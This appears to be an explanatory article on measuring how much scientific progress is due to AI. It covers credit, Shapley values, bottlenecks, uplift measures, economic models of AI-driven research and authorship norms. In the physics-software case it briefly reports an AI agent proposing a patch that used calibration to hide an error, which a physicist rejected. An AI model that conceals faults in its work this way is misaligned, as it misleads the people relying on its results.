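# Measuring how much scientific progress is due to AI rather than humans

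## What it means to attribute a discovery to AI

Attributing scientific progress to artificial intelligence (AI) means working out how much of it comes from AI systems and how much from people. This became a practical problem in the 2020s, when systems that write code, prove theorems and search databases with little supervision joined older ones that only made predictions. Journals, patent offices, research funders and economic forecasters need an answer for different purposes. For example, a journal editor has to decide whose names go on a paper, while a forecaster wants to know how much slower science would move without AI.

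### AI systems and the stages of research

The term "AI" covers programs that do very different amounts of a scientist's job. Some are predictors, which people train for a single task. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and a public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that people give a predictor its problem, training data and measure of success. Self-driving laboratories do more of the job. Software picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one.

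Large language models are more general. They learn from huge collections of text and can produce prose, code and mathematics. Developers build an agent by connecting such a model to tools and letting it work towards a goal. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes an agent as a system that plans how to reach a goal, breaks the work into steps, runs several subagents in parallel and corrects errors as it goes. Most of the argument about attribution concerns agents, because a single agent can carry out several consecutive stages of research.

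Those stages are, roughly in order, choosing a question, forming an idea that might answer it, testing the idea, verifying the result and writing it up. Fields divide the stages differently. For research on AI itself, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI is used more in some stages than in others, so *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes that authors report its involvement stage by stage. People still mostly choose the question. King finds that present systems usually work in domains that humans picked and rarely decide for themselves which problems are important.

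Verification varies most from field to field. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A system that produces thousands of candidates can therefore reach a finished result in mathematics, while in biology the candidates must wait for laboratory tests.

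### Work share, credit and counterfactual contribution

Somebody who asks how much of a discovery is due to AI may have any of these in mind:

- Work share is the fraction of research tasks, hours or output that AI carried out, whatever difference it made to the result.
- Credit is the recognition that a community gives for a result, through authorship, inventorship, acknowledgement or citation.
- Counterfactual contribution is the difference between the progress that happened and the progress that would have happened without AI.

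A hypothetical case shows how widely the answers can differ. A mathematician, Ana, picks an open problem about prime numbers and gives it to an AI system, which returns a proof after nine hours. Ana spends three working weeks, about 120 hours, checking the proof line by line. The proof is correct, and she publishes it.

The AI did all of the work if we count steps of the proof, but about 7% if we count hours. Credit depends on the journal, but Ana is probably the only author, with a note thanking the AI system or its maker. Suppose a team in another city, working without AI, was two months away from the same theorem. Then AI's counterfactual contribution was only to bring the result forward by two months. If nobody else was working on the problem, the result might have taken another thirty years without AI. Ana's paper and her records of who did what would look the same in both cases.

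Real projects are messier than Ana's. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted work in information theory, describes two examples. In one, people develop most of a proof but use AI for a single lemma, an intermediate result, that gets them past the decisive obstacle. In the other, AI generates most of an argument that would fail without one human correction. Labeling the first result "human-proved" and the second "AI-proved" would leave out the AI's lemma and the human correction, both of which are essential.

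*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a project in which a physicist supervised an AI agent that was writing scientific software. The agent accounted for most of the session time, implementing, debugging and transcribing. The physicist spent a small fraction of the time but redesigned the architecture, rejected a patch that would have used calibration to hide an error, and identified the correct formula for one physical effect. The paper argues that contribution should reflect "irreplaceability, not volume", since no agent in the study could have replaced the physicist at those three points. However, this is only one project, and irreplaceability depends on what agents can do at the time. A better agent might make the same three interventions a year later, and the physicist would then get less credit for the same work.

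People who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about who deserves credit, so more log data would not settle the question. King would give an AI system substantive credit if it supplied the essential hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof, and the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, denies authorship to any such system, arguing that nobody can hold it morally responsible for its contributions.

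Scientific communities also have their own habits in assigning credit. Manyika (2026) recounts in *Introductory Notes* that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for protein design and structure prediction. Hassabis and Jumper received it for work on AlphaFold, and the program got no share. Prizes have sometimes left out human contributors too. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a doctoral student, noticed the odd recurring signal that turned out to be the first known pulsar. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, received a Nobel Prize for the discovery and she did not.

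In September 2026 a dispute in molecular biology raised all of these issues. The AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system associated with an array of DNA repeats, a pattern like the one behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the work needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, 950 agents worked for 21 hours and flagged the pattern around an enzyme that biologists already knew. The agents did a large share of the search, although people had set up the programme and human scientists run the laboratory experiments.

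Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the pattern. If he is right, the 950 agents' counterfactual contribution to knowledge of the pattern is small, perhaps only making it public sooner than the Copenhagen team would have, but their work share is unchanged. Mestre's team had also been sharing its research with Claude, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports, and Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, which Anthropic denies.

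### Output and progress

Scientific output is the countable products of research, such as papers, patents and proofs. Progress is the change in what people know, understand or can use. Output is much easier to measure, because each item has a date, a title and a place in a database, and two people who run the same search on the same database get the same number. Progress has no natural unit. Its size may become clear only years later, and judging it takes experts, who disagree.

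Research output and discoveries can grow at very different rates. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counted about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26% in a year, but described the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short. The publication count is also an imprecise measure of AI's output, because an "AI-related" paper may be one that people wrote about AI or with a little help from it. King similarly argues that when a system takes an idea all the way to a finished manuscript, producing a well-formed paper is not the same as having an insight, and that one deep explanation may be worth more than hundreds of narrow optimisations.

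The enzyme system is a good example of AI output whose value nobody can yet judge. According to Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, the company's own experts do not know what the system does. Lucas Harrington, a biologist whose critical post about the announcement spread widely, argued that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery lies in finding out what it is for. That seems to fit the work so far. But CRISPR also entered the literature as an unexplained repeat in bacterial DNA, so a low estimate of the system's value today could prove wrong in ten years.

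Mathematics avoids only part of the problem. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but deciding how important the result is still takes judgement. After OpenAI's agents solved a million-dollar problem in September 2026, a Scientific American article accepted the solution and discussed whether it was the result mathematicians cared about most.

### The baseline problem

Measuring counterfactual contribution requires defining what "without AI" means. Astronomers could not have found pulsars without radio telescopes, but nobody says that a telescope discovered them, because people designed the instrument, pointed it at the sky and interpreted the readings. People also build AI systems, train them on human work and give them problems, so by the same reasoning AI contributes nothing of its own. If we instead count everything that could not have been discovered without the instrument,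 telescopes account for most of modern astronomy.

An estimate of AI's contribution is meaningful only relative to a specific alternative, such as a world with no AI or one in which AI stopped improving in 2024. It also has to account for what researchers would have done in that alternative, where they would have spent the same money and time on other methods.

Unlike a telescope, a language model is trained on other people's work, which complicates attribution. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) observes that language models combine patterns from very many documents without keeping citation links to them, so work done with AI may contain ideas whose originators go uncredited. A mathematician made this complaint about OpenAI's models in September 2026. Where the complaint is justified, part of what looks like AI's contribution is earlier human work that went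 uncredited.

Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that some AI systems can't be treated as just another instrument, like a microscope or a supercomputer, though many scientists would treat them that way. Their main example is online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few bins as possible. Two standard rules for choosing a bin had long dominated. Researchers had a language model write new rules as short programs, scored each program automatically on test sequences, and fed the best ones back to the model for improvement. After roughly a million rounds, the process produced a rule that nobody had considered. It packs items tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use.

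Duede and Friedman hold that discovering something means revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge, and that the AI system bridged one. They say a pocket calculator and the polymerase chain reaction (the standard way of copying DNA) don't do this, because they only speed up the search for answers that people could in principle already get. They add that calling the system a discoverer does not make it a scientist or a candidate for prizes. The distinction between a discoverer and a tool is less clear than they suggest, because people chose the packing problem, wrote the scoring program and built the loop. Some of the scientists with whom they discussed the argument held that the system's designers were the discoverers. The argument also doesn't address what would have happened without the system, which can bridge a gap that somebody else would have bridged the following month.

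The comparison with instruments fits agents less well, because agents make some of the choices that used to be left to the user, such as where to point a telescope. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) sets out criteria for an agent that discovers mathematics autonomously. Such an agent would propose new concepts as well as theorems, select the few results worth reporting, give reasons for the selection and produce a research programme. If an agent met all these criteria, people would have little to do except supply computing power and read the results, and it would no longer be true that "people pointed it at the problem". Today's agents fall between instruments and this kind of agent. They choose many of the steps within a project, but people still choose most of the projects.

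### Takeoff

Attribution matters especially when the science is AI research, because it affects forecasts of a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. In this feedback loop, AI systems find improvements that lead to more capable AI systems, which find further improvements. The loop's strength depends on how much of the research AI can carry out. If AI writes all the code but people still choose the experiments, the loop can run no faster than people choose them. Even if AI did everything else, a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it. Forecasts of a takeoff therefore depend on estimates of how far automation has gone and what difference it makes, and Chan and colleagues find the data poor on both. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, mostly cover software engineering and provide little evidence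 of how well AI chooses research ideas. Workplace figures can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generates 50% of its new code, but this figure measures AI's share of the work, not how much faster Google's research now moves.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

The table relates the main kinds of evidence to the three questions. A natural experiment (fourth row) is an event that happens to give some researchers access to AI but not others, so the two groups can be compared.

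| Kind of evidence | Work share | Credit | Counterfactual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship and disclosure records | Partly: only what authors report | Yes | No |
| Registers of solved problems | Partly, if entries record who did what | Partly | A hint, from how long each problem had stood open |
| Papers, citations and patents | Partly, where AI use is visible | Yes | Only with a sound comparison group |
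| Trials and natural experiments | Rarely | No | Yes, for the people and tasks studied |
| Surveys of researchers | Yes, as estimates | Opinions only | Yes, as guesses |
| AI companies' internal records | Yes, often in detail | No | Partly |
| Trends in the rate of discovery | No | No | Partly: other causes can also bend a trend |

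## Theory: why work share, credit and speed-up differ

Counterfactual contributions do not have to add up to 100%. Suppose that Ana, the mathematician who published her AI system's proof, could never have proved the theorem alone, and that nobody else would have given the system that problem. If either had been missing, there would have been no proof, so each has a counterfactual contribution of 100%, and the two sum to 200%. Suppose instead that Ana would have found the proof anyway, and that the system would have found it for some other user. Removing either one changes nothing, so each contribution is 0%, and the two sum to 0% even though the theorem was proved.

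Dividing money or credit by how much would be lost without each contributor can hand out too much or too little. *Shapley values an introductory example* describes a card game in which three players pool their cards into a hand worth 300. Removing one player lowers its value by 200, 200 or 100, depending on who leaves, so the three contributions add up to 500, more than the 300 available to share.

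Counterfactual credit can also distort incentives. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example with two donors, Alice and Bob. If both give to the same project, the world gains 15 units of benefit and each donor can claim all 15. If they give to separate projects, the world gains 20 but each can claim only 10. Each donor therefore looks better in the first case, even though it produces less benefit. A research funder who ranked teams and AI tools by counterfactual contribution could make the same mistake by favouring projects in which many contributors are each indispensable.

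### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a joint result into shares that always sum to the whole. Imagine that the contributors join the project one at a time, and note how much the project's value rises when each arrives. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that rise over every possible order of arrival. With one human and one AI system there are only two orders, so

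AI's share = ½ × (value with AI alone − value with nobody) + ½ × (value with both − value with the human alone).

If a result needs both Ana and the AI system, the AI system adds nothing when it arrives first and 100% of the value when it arrives second, which averages to 50%. If either could have produced the result alone, the AI system adds 100% when it arrives first and nothing when it arrives second, again averaging 50%. Ana gets the other half in both cases. The shares are unequal when one contributor could have produced more of the value alone than the other. For example, if the AI system alone could have produced 60% of the value and Ana alone 20%, the AI system adds 60% when it arrives first and 80% when it arrives second, so it gets 70% on average and Ana gets 30%.

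Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and a contributor's share of several projects combined is the sum of their shares in each. Anyone who accepts the conditions must therefore accept the rule, but the conditions are stipulations about fairness, which no experiment could confirm.

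The list of contributors is also a choice. If Ana's colleague Ben had to check the proof before anyone would believe it, there are three necessary contributors, and the AI system's share falls from a half to a third although it did the same work. Counting the company that built the system would lower the share to a quarter. The calculation also depends on what each party would have achieved alone, which nobody observed.

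The Shapley value gives equal shares in both of Ana's cases, although the theorem depended on the system in the first and the purchase made no difference in the second. A buyer of AI systems most needs to know whether the system made a difference, so the Shapley value, which is a rule for credit, cannot replace an estimate of counterfactual contribution. It also does not match how people give credit in practice. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers about writing with AI and found that the credit they assigned varied with the type of contribution, its amount and who took the initiative. The Shapley value counts initiative only if it changes the value of the result.

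### Bottlenecks

Speed raises a different problem, because AI can do most of a project without making it much faster. A bottleneck is a part of the research process that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the whole. Take a project that lasts one year, with steps that must follow one another, and let AI make a fraction f of the work free, so that it takes no time at all. The rest still takes 1 − f of a year. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

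speed-up = 1 / (1 − f).

If AI cuts the time for half of the work to zero (f = 0.5), the project goes twice as fast. At f = 0.9 it goes ten times as fast, and at 0.95 twenty times. The last few per cent matter most because halving the remaining work doubles the speed.

AI usually takes some time to do its share of the work, however. If it does its fraction f of the work β times as fast as people did, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − f) + f/β). With f = 0.9 and β = 10, the speed-up is 5.3, compared with 10 if AI's work took no time. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much faster a program will run when one part of it is sped up.

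AI can also create work. Ana spent 120 hours checking a proof that took the system nine hours to find. If she could have found and written up her own proof in 258 hours, the system made the project only twice as fast, even though it produced every step of the argument.

The fraction f has to be a share of the time the work took before AI. Shares of something else, such as lines of code, can be much larger. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than speeding up everyone's work tenfold, depending on how the work is counted. For example, people still spend time learning enough about a task to tell an AI system what to do, and it is unclear whether that time belongs to the human share or the AI share.

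### Three measures of uplift

The bottleneck formula assumes that people do the same project with AI as without it. In practice they change what they do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore distinguishes three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI raises productivity:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the tasks people did before AI would take without it than with it.
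- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks people choose now that they have AI.
- Uplift in value is the value of what people produce with AI, divided by the value of what they produced before.

The first and third bullets can differ a lot, as METR shows with the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day. She takes an hour to write either a document or a pull request (a batch of code changes submitted for review). Before AI, she writes four of each per day. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. She still splits her day equally between the two, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

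Her old tasks took eight hours and would take six with AI, an uplift of 8/6, or 33%. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, an uplift of 12/8, or 50%. The uplift in value is between these two figures. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

The order follows from the options she turned down. With AI, she could have kept her old mix and done a third more of everything. She chose a different mix, which must be worth at least as much to her, so her uplift in value is at least 33%. Before AI, she could have done two-thirds of her new mix in eight hours. She chose four of each instead, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds of the new one, and her uplift in value is at most 50%.

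A larger speed-up widens the gap between the measures. Suppose a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one hour now, with the same rule for value. METR calculates that the same person's uplift on the same day is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the general result, which economists have long used to measure the cost of living. The result requires that twice as much of everything be worth twice as much, which is doubtful in science, where the second paper on a question may add less than the first. It also requires that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and know how much AI really speeds up each one.

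When those last conditions fail, the order can reverse. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to write a document and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite. She moves time towards pull requests and ends up with four documents and six pull requests. Her uplift is 33% on old tasks, 25% on new tasks and 22% in value.

| Case | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
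|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests twice as fast | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Pull requests five times as fast | 67% | 124% | 200% |
| Documents twice as fast, engineer mistaken | 33% | 22% | 25% |

METR notes other reasons why the order may not hold. People may practise with AI now because they expect it to be useful later, and there is no standard way to divide a working day into tasks. Survey answers about speed and about value can differ for the same reasons that these measures do.

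METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it take so little effort. The name compares such tasks to a luxury car whose price suddenly falls to that of an ordinary one, so that people who would never have paid the old price now drive one. *Formal Uplift* gives the example of one of its two authors, who started building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would once have taken months and now takes minutes, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth months of his time. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples from work, such as redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check.

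For tasks like these, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any factor. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) imagines someone who spends five minutes a day using a chatbot for literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. This person seems to do sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day, but without the chatbot would not have spent a whole day on literature reviews.

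However, a task that nobody did before may still be important. It was worth less than the effort it would have taken, but that effort may have been enormous. No laboratory would have determined 200 million protein structures by experiment, yet AlphaFold's predictions of them are valuable. We cannot distinguish such a case from an app that nobody needed by looking only at time savings.

### Substitution between tasks

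How much people gain from a speed-up depends on how readily they can shift effort towards the tasks that AI makes cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. At ε = 0, people need the tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, to borrow Kwa's comparison. At high values one task can stand in for another, like butter and margarine. Cunningham gives the gain as

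new output / old output = ((1 − s) + s·β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1)),

where s is the share of working time that the affected tasks took before AI and β is how many times faster AI makes them. At ε = 1 the exponent is undefined, but the formula approaches β^s as ε nears 1.

The table applies it to AI that speeds up half of a researcher's work fivefold (s = 0.5, β = 5).

| Elasticity of substitution, ε | Output, relative to before | Output if AI were infinitely fast | Share of time on the affected tasks afterwards |
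|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 | 2.24 | No limit | 50% |
| 2 | 3.0 | No limit | 83% |

The first row repeats the bottleneck formula, which gives the smallest possible gain for people who divide their time well. The largest possible gain is β itself, which is fivefold here. The same AI system could therefore raise output by 67% in one field and 200% in another, even if it sped up the same share of the work by the same amount in both.

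The last column shows how to find ε from time records. ε is below 1 if researchers spend less of their week on the affected tasks after they get AI, and above 1 if they spend more. Cunningham therefore recommends recording time shares before and after AI.

A time share measured only after people start using AI can be badly misleading. With ε = 2, a fivefold speed-up on tasks that take 10% of a person's time raises output by 40% if the 10% was measured before AI. It raises output by only 8.7% if the 10% was measured after AI, because people have already moved towards those tasks and spent little time on them before. At ε = 0 the two results are reversed. Cunningham guesses that tasks done with language models are mostly substitutes for other work, so gains calculated from today's use would tend to be too high.

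METR applies this reasoning to Tamkin and McCrory's published estimate that the chatbot Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages, estimated that it makes those tasks five times faster, and assumed ε = 1. But a task such as "write documents" is actually a group of tasks, and people probably bring Claude the ones it speeds up most. METR thinks 17% is probably too high, because the fivefold gain may not hold for the rest of the group.

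The formula treats ε as constant, which is a reasonable approximation for small changes. But after a very large fall in cost, people may find entirely new uses for a task. Cunningham argues that one would then need to know how much of the task they would do at every cost between the old one and the new one.

### From researchers to whole fields

A researcher's uplift differs from a field's progress multiplier, which is how many times faster the whole field advances with AI than without it. Fields need more than labour to advance. AI research, for instance, also needs computing power (compute) to test ideas at scale. Models of AI that improves AI, such as the one in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), include human labour, compute and data as possible bottlenecks.

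A common way to combine two inputs is to raise each to a power and multiply them. If labour and compute both have an exponent of one half,

research output = labour^½ × compute^½.

Suppose AI doubles effective labour, so that the existing staff achieve what twice as many hours of unaided work would. Output then rises by a factor of 2^½, or about 1.41. Doubling output through labour alone takes a fourfold increase in labour, and a tenfold increase only roughly triples output. If the laboratory doubles its compute as well, output doubles.

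Kwa estimates Anthropic's research speed-up from its coding output in two steps. The company's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding made up half of their work before AI and ε = 1, their research output rose by a factor of 8^½, or 2.83. Kwa then gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, which lowers the factor for the speed of the whole research effort to 1.77, before any correction for code that is longer or less useful than it used to be.

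The exponents are guesses, and small changes to them noticeably change the estimated speed-up. Redwood Research uses the same 0.55 but considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, making labour four times faster would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. Redwood Research also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. On its central assumptions, making labour four times faster therefore speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.75.

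These assumptions underlie a dispute about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026. Technical staff estimated their uplift at about fourfold on average. Anthropic concluded that overall progress was still less than twice as fast, because researchers need compute to test promising ideas, and that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research replied that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough. If a fortyfold uplift only doubles the pace, the exponent on labour is just under 0.2, well below Redwood Research's range. Anthropic and Redwood Research may also mean different things by uplift. A fourfold gain on the tasks staff now choose speeds up progress much less than having everyone work four times faster at everything.

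Multiplying powers of labour and compute also sets the elasticity of substitution between them to 1, so that enough labour could always make up for scarce compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this elasticity from data on AI companies and gets contradictory results. Labour and compute are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but in an alternative that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero and extra labour achieves little without extra compute. The paper has little data on compute and wages, so the question remains open.

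### How economists model AI in the production of ideas

Most economic models treat research as a set of tasks, some of which machines can do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) gives three quantities that determine AI's effect on a field: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. His main example assumes that machines account for a third of research spending and that tasks are hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution, ε, of 0.5). If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, because the rest need equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

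Having machines take over more of the human tasks makes a much larger difference. If infinitely capable machines also took over a quarter of what human researchers now do, progress would be four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. Jones therefore expects results to differ greatly by field. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, while drug development and particle physics depend on experiments.

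The evidence for strong bottlenecks is suggestive but indirect. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) cites his earlier work, which found that research inputs were hard to substitute for one another in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields it covered. That work compared teams of different people, not different machines. Jones also points out that a computer does in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of economics has not sped up to match. He explains that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI system that could choose good hypotheses would remove that bottleneck, so the record of earlier computers is a weak guide to such a system.

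*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) uses a formula that gives more optimistic results. It treats scientific productivity as the product of productivity in four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates such as drug molecules, and testing them. Doubling productivity in any one stage therefore doubles the total, however slow the others are. Under the bottleneck formula, doubling the speed of one of four equal stages would speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1.14. Agrawal et al. do discuss bottlenecks, and they expect human judgement to remain indispensable in some stages.

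The best-known disagreement is between Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones. Acemoglu estimated that over ten years AI would raise total factor productivity, the output that growth in labour and capital does not explain, by at most 0.55%, and GDP by at most 0.9%. Jones has considered, as a thought experiment, a scenario in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year. Agrawal and colleagues trace the gap to the part of the economy each studied. Acemoglu studied AI taking over tasks in producing goods and services, while Jones studied AI that produces ideas, which can raise growth year after year.

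Acemoglu left changes to the process of science out of the estimate because such advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame", so the low figure is not evidence that AI does little for science. For mathematics the exclusion already looks wrong, since AI agents solved a million-dollar problem two years into the ten-year period, though a proof may do little for GDP by 2034. The estimate also depends on other assumptions. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) notes that Acemoglu separates easy-to-learn tasks, whose results anyone can check objectively, from hard-to-learn ones that need judgement in context. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of the empirical choices and got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, against less than 0.1 for Acemoglu.

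Charles Jones has moved closer to Acemoglu on the next few decades. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the term "weak links" for the tasks that hold everything else back. They calculate that infinite productivity in everything software does now, about 2% of the US economy, would raise GDP by about 2% if ε = 0.5. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they estimate is a third of the economy, would raise GDP by 18% if ε = 0.3.

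They then let automation speed up the production of ideas, which leads to further automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points to a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

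## Authorship rules, disclosure statements and autonomy scales

Economic models of research need an estimate of the share of tasks that AI performs. This share is hard to estimate from the bylines of published papers, which exclude AI systems because authors are expected not only to have done the work but also to answer for it if it turns out to be wrong.

Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. COPE holds that AI tools can't be authors because "they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" (quoted in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026). They also can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright, since they are not legal entities. Caparelli Piochi's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a poster at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, adds that an AI system can't testify in a misconduct investigation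 or face professional sanctions for inventing data.

The rule that only humans can be authors makes bylines useless for measuring AI's work. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes several papers that involved Aletheia, a mathematics agent built at Google DeepMind. The agent produced all of the mathematics in one paper, which calculates quantities called eigenweights. In another, on arithmetic volumes, its contribution was minor and the human authors could have done that part without it. Both papers list only human authors, so a count of names would put AI's share at zero in each. Feng and colleagues list only humans even where an AI contribution "would traditionally merit co-authorship". They argue that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, which a computer check of the proof cannot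 guarantee.

### Companies and AI systems as authors

AI companies departed from this convention in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the unit distance problem, a question Paul Erdős posed about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The technical paper listed "OpenAI" as its author. When a blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result. Anthropic then announced its own solution, in a paper that listed Claude as an author.

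The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who tells this story on the blog Computational Complexity, accepts the company byline in this case. He compares it to the physics paper that verified the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and nearly three thousand names at the end. He thinks OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model if it publishes the paper. One reader replied that OpenAI could easily have done so already, and suspected it had left the names out as marketing before selling shares to the public.

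Fortnow would treat a model as a tool once its maker releases it. An outside mathematician who solved an open problem with the public version would disclose the model's role but would not list OpenAI as an author. The same proof from the same model would therefore carry OpenAI's name before the release and the mathematician's name after it. The number of papers that name AI companies as authors would depend partly on when the companies release their models.

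The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) takes the opposite position, reserving both credit and responsibility for humans. Part of the reasoning is that the output of models often doesn't credit its human sources, so naming the system as the author would further hide the "collective human labor behind a result". The declaration grew out of a conference of about 60 people in September 2025 and appeared the following June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

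In August 2026, OpenAI presented ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent who did the work. OpenAI's staff had prepared the manuscripts and translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. They accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness but did not claim credit for the mathematics, whereas a byline combines the two.

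Michael Harris, a mathematician who helped to write the declaration, defends this statement in *Quick clarification on authorship* as a political choice about how mathematicians want to organise their field. He concedes that nobody can deduce human authorship from an abstract concept of the author. He also points out that the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher in computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human, so OpenAI would have to name people to publish in the association's journals.

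Harris's readers disagreed. One argued that credit and blame should go to the same party, so a company that wants credit for its software's successes should accept liability for the software's failures. Another wanted to allow AI systems as co-authors, since the human authors must already answer for the whole paper. This would at least show AI's larger contributions on bylines, though it would need a threshold for what counts as large.

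The essay *The Leiden Declaration* points out that mathematicians usually cite the results they use directly but not the earlier results those depend on. As AI-generated proofs build on one another, the people whose work underlies them will therefore disappear from the citations, even if every AI system cites perfectly and no AI is listed as an author.

The policy of whoever publishes these papers determines whose names appear on them, regardless of who deserves credit. A proof generated entirely by a model may appear under the name of a company, the model or a mathematician.

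### Disclosure rates

Disclosure statements can carry more information. They describe how the authors used AI, usually at the end of a paper's introduction or in its acknowledgements. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed statements, and begins with an example. Kretschmer used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, search for legal precedents, recall words from their definitions and help with the bibliography, but wrote all of the text without AI.

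To find out how common such statements are, the mathematician Hendrik De Bie read every new preprint in two areas of mathematics during one week of September 2026. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, sorted the 152 papers as follows:

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for other purposes, such as language or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
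| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| No statement | 85 | 55.9% |

The true share of papers whose authors used AI for the mathematics is between 35%, if nobody who omitted a statement used it, and 91%, if all of them did. Among the 67 papers with a statement, 79% reported using AI for the mathematics. The share is probably lower among the rest, because authors who used AI have more reason to write a statement.

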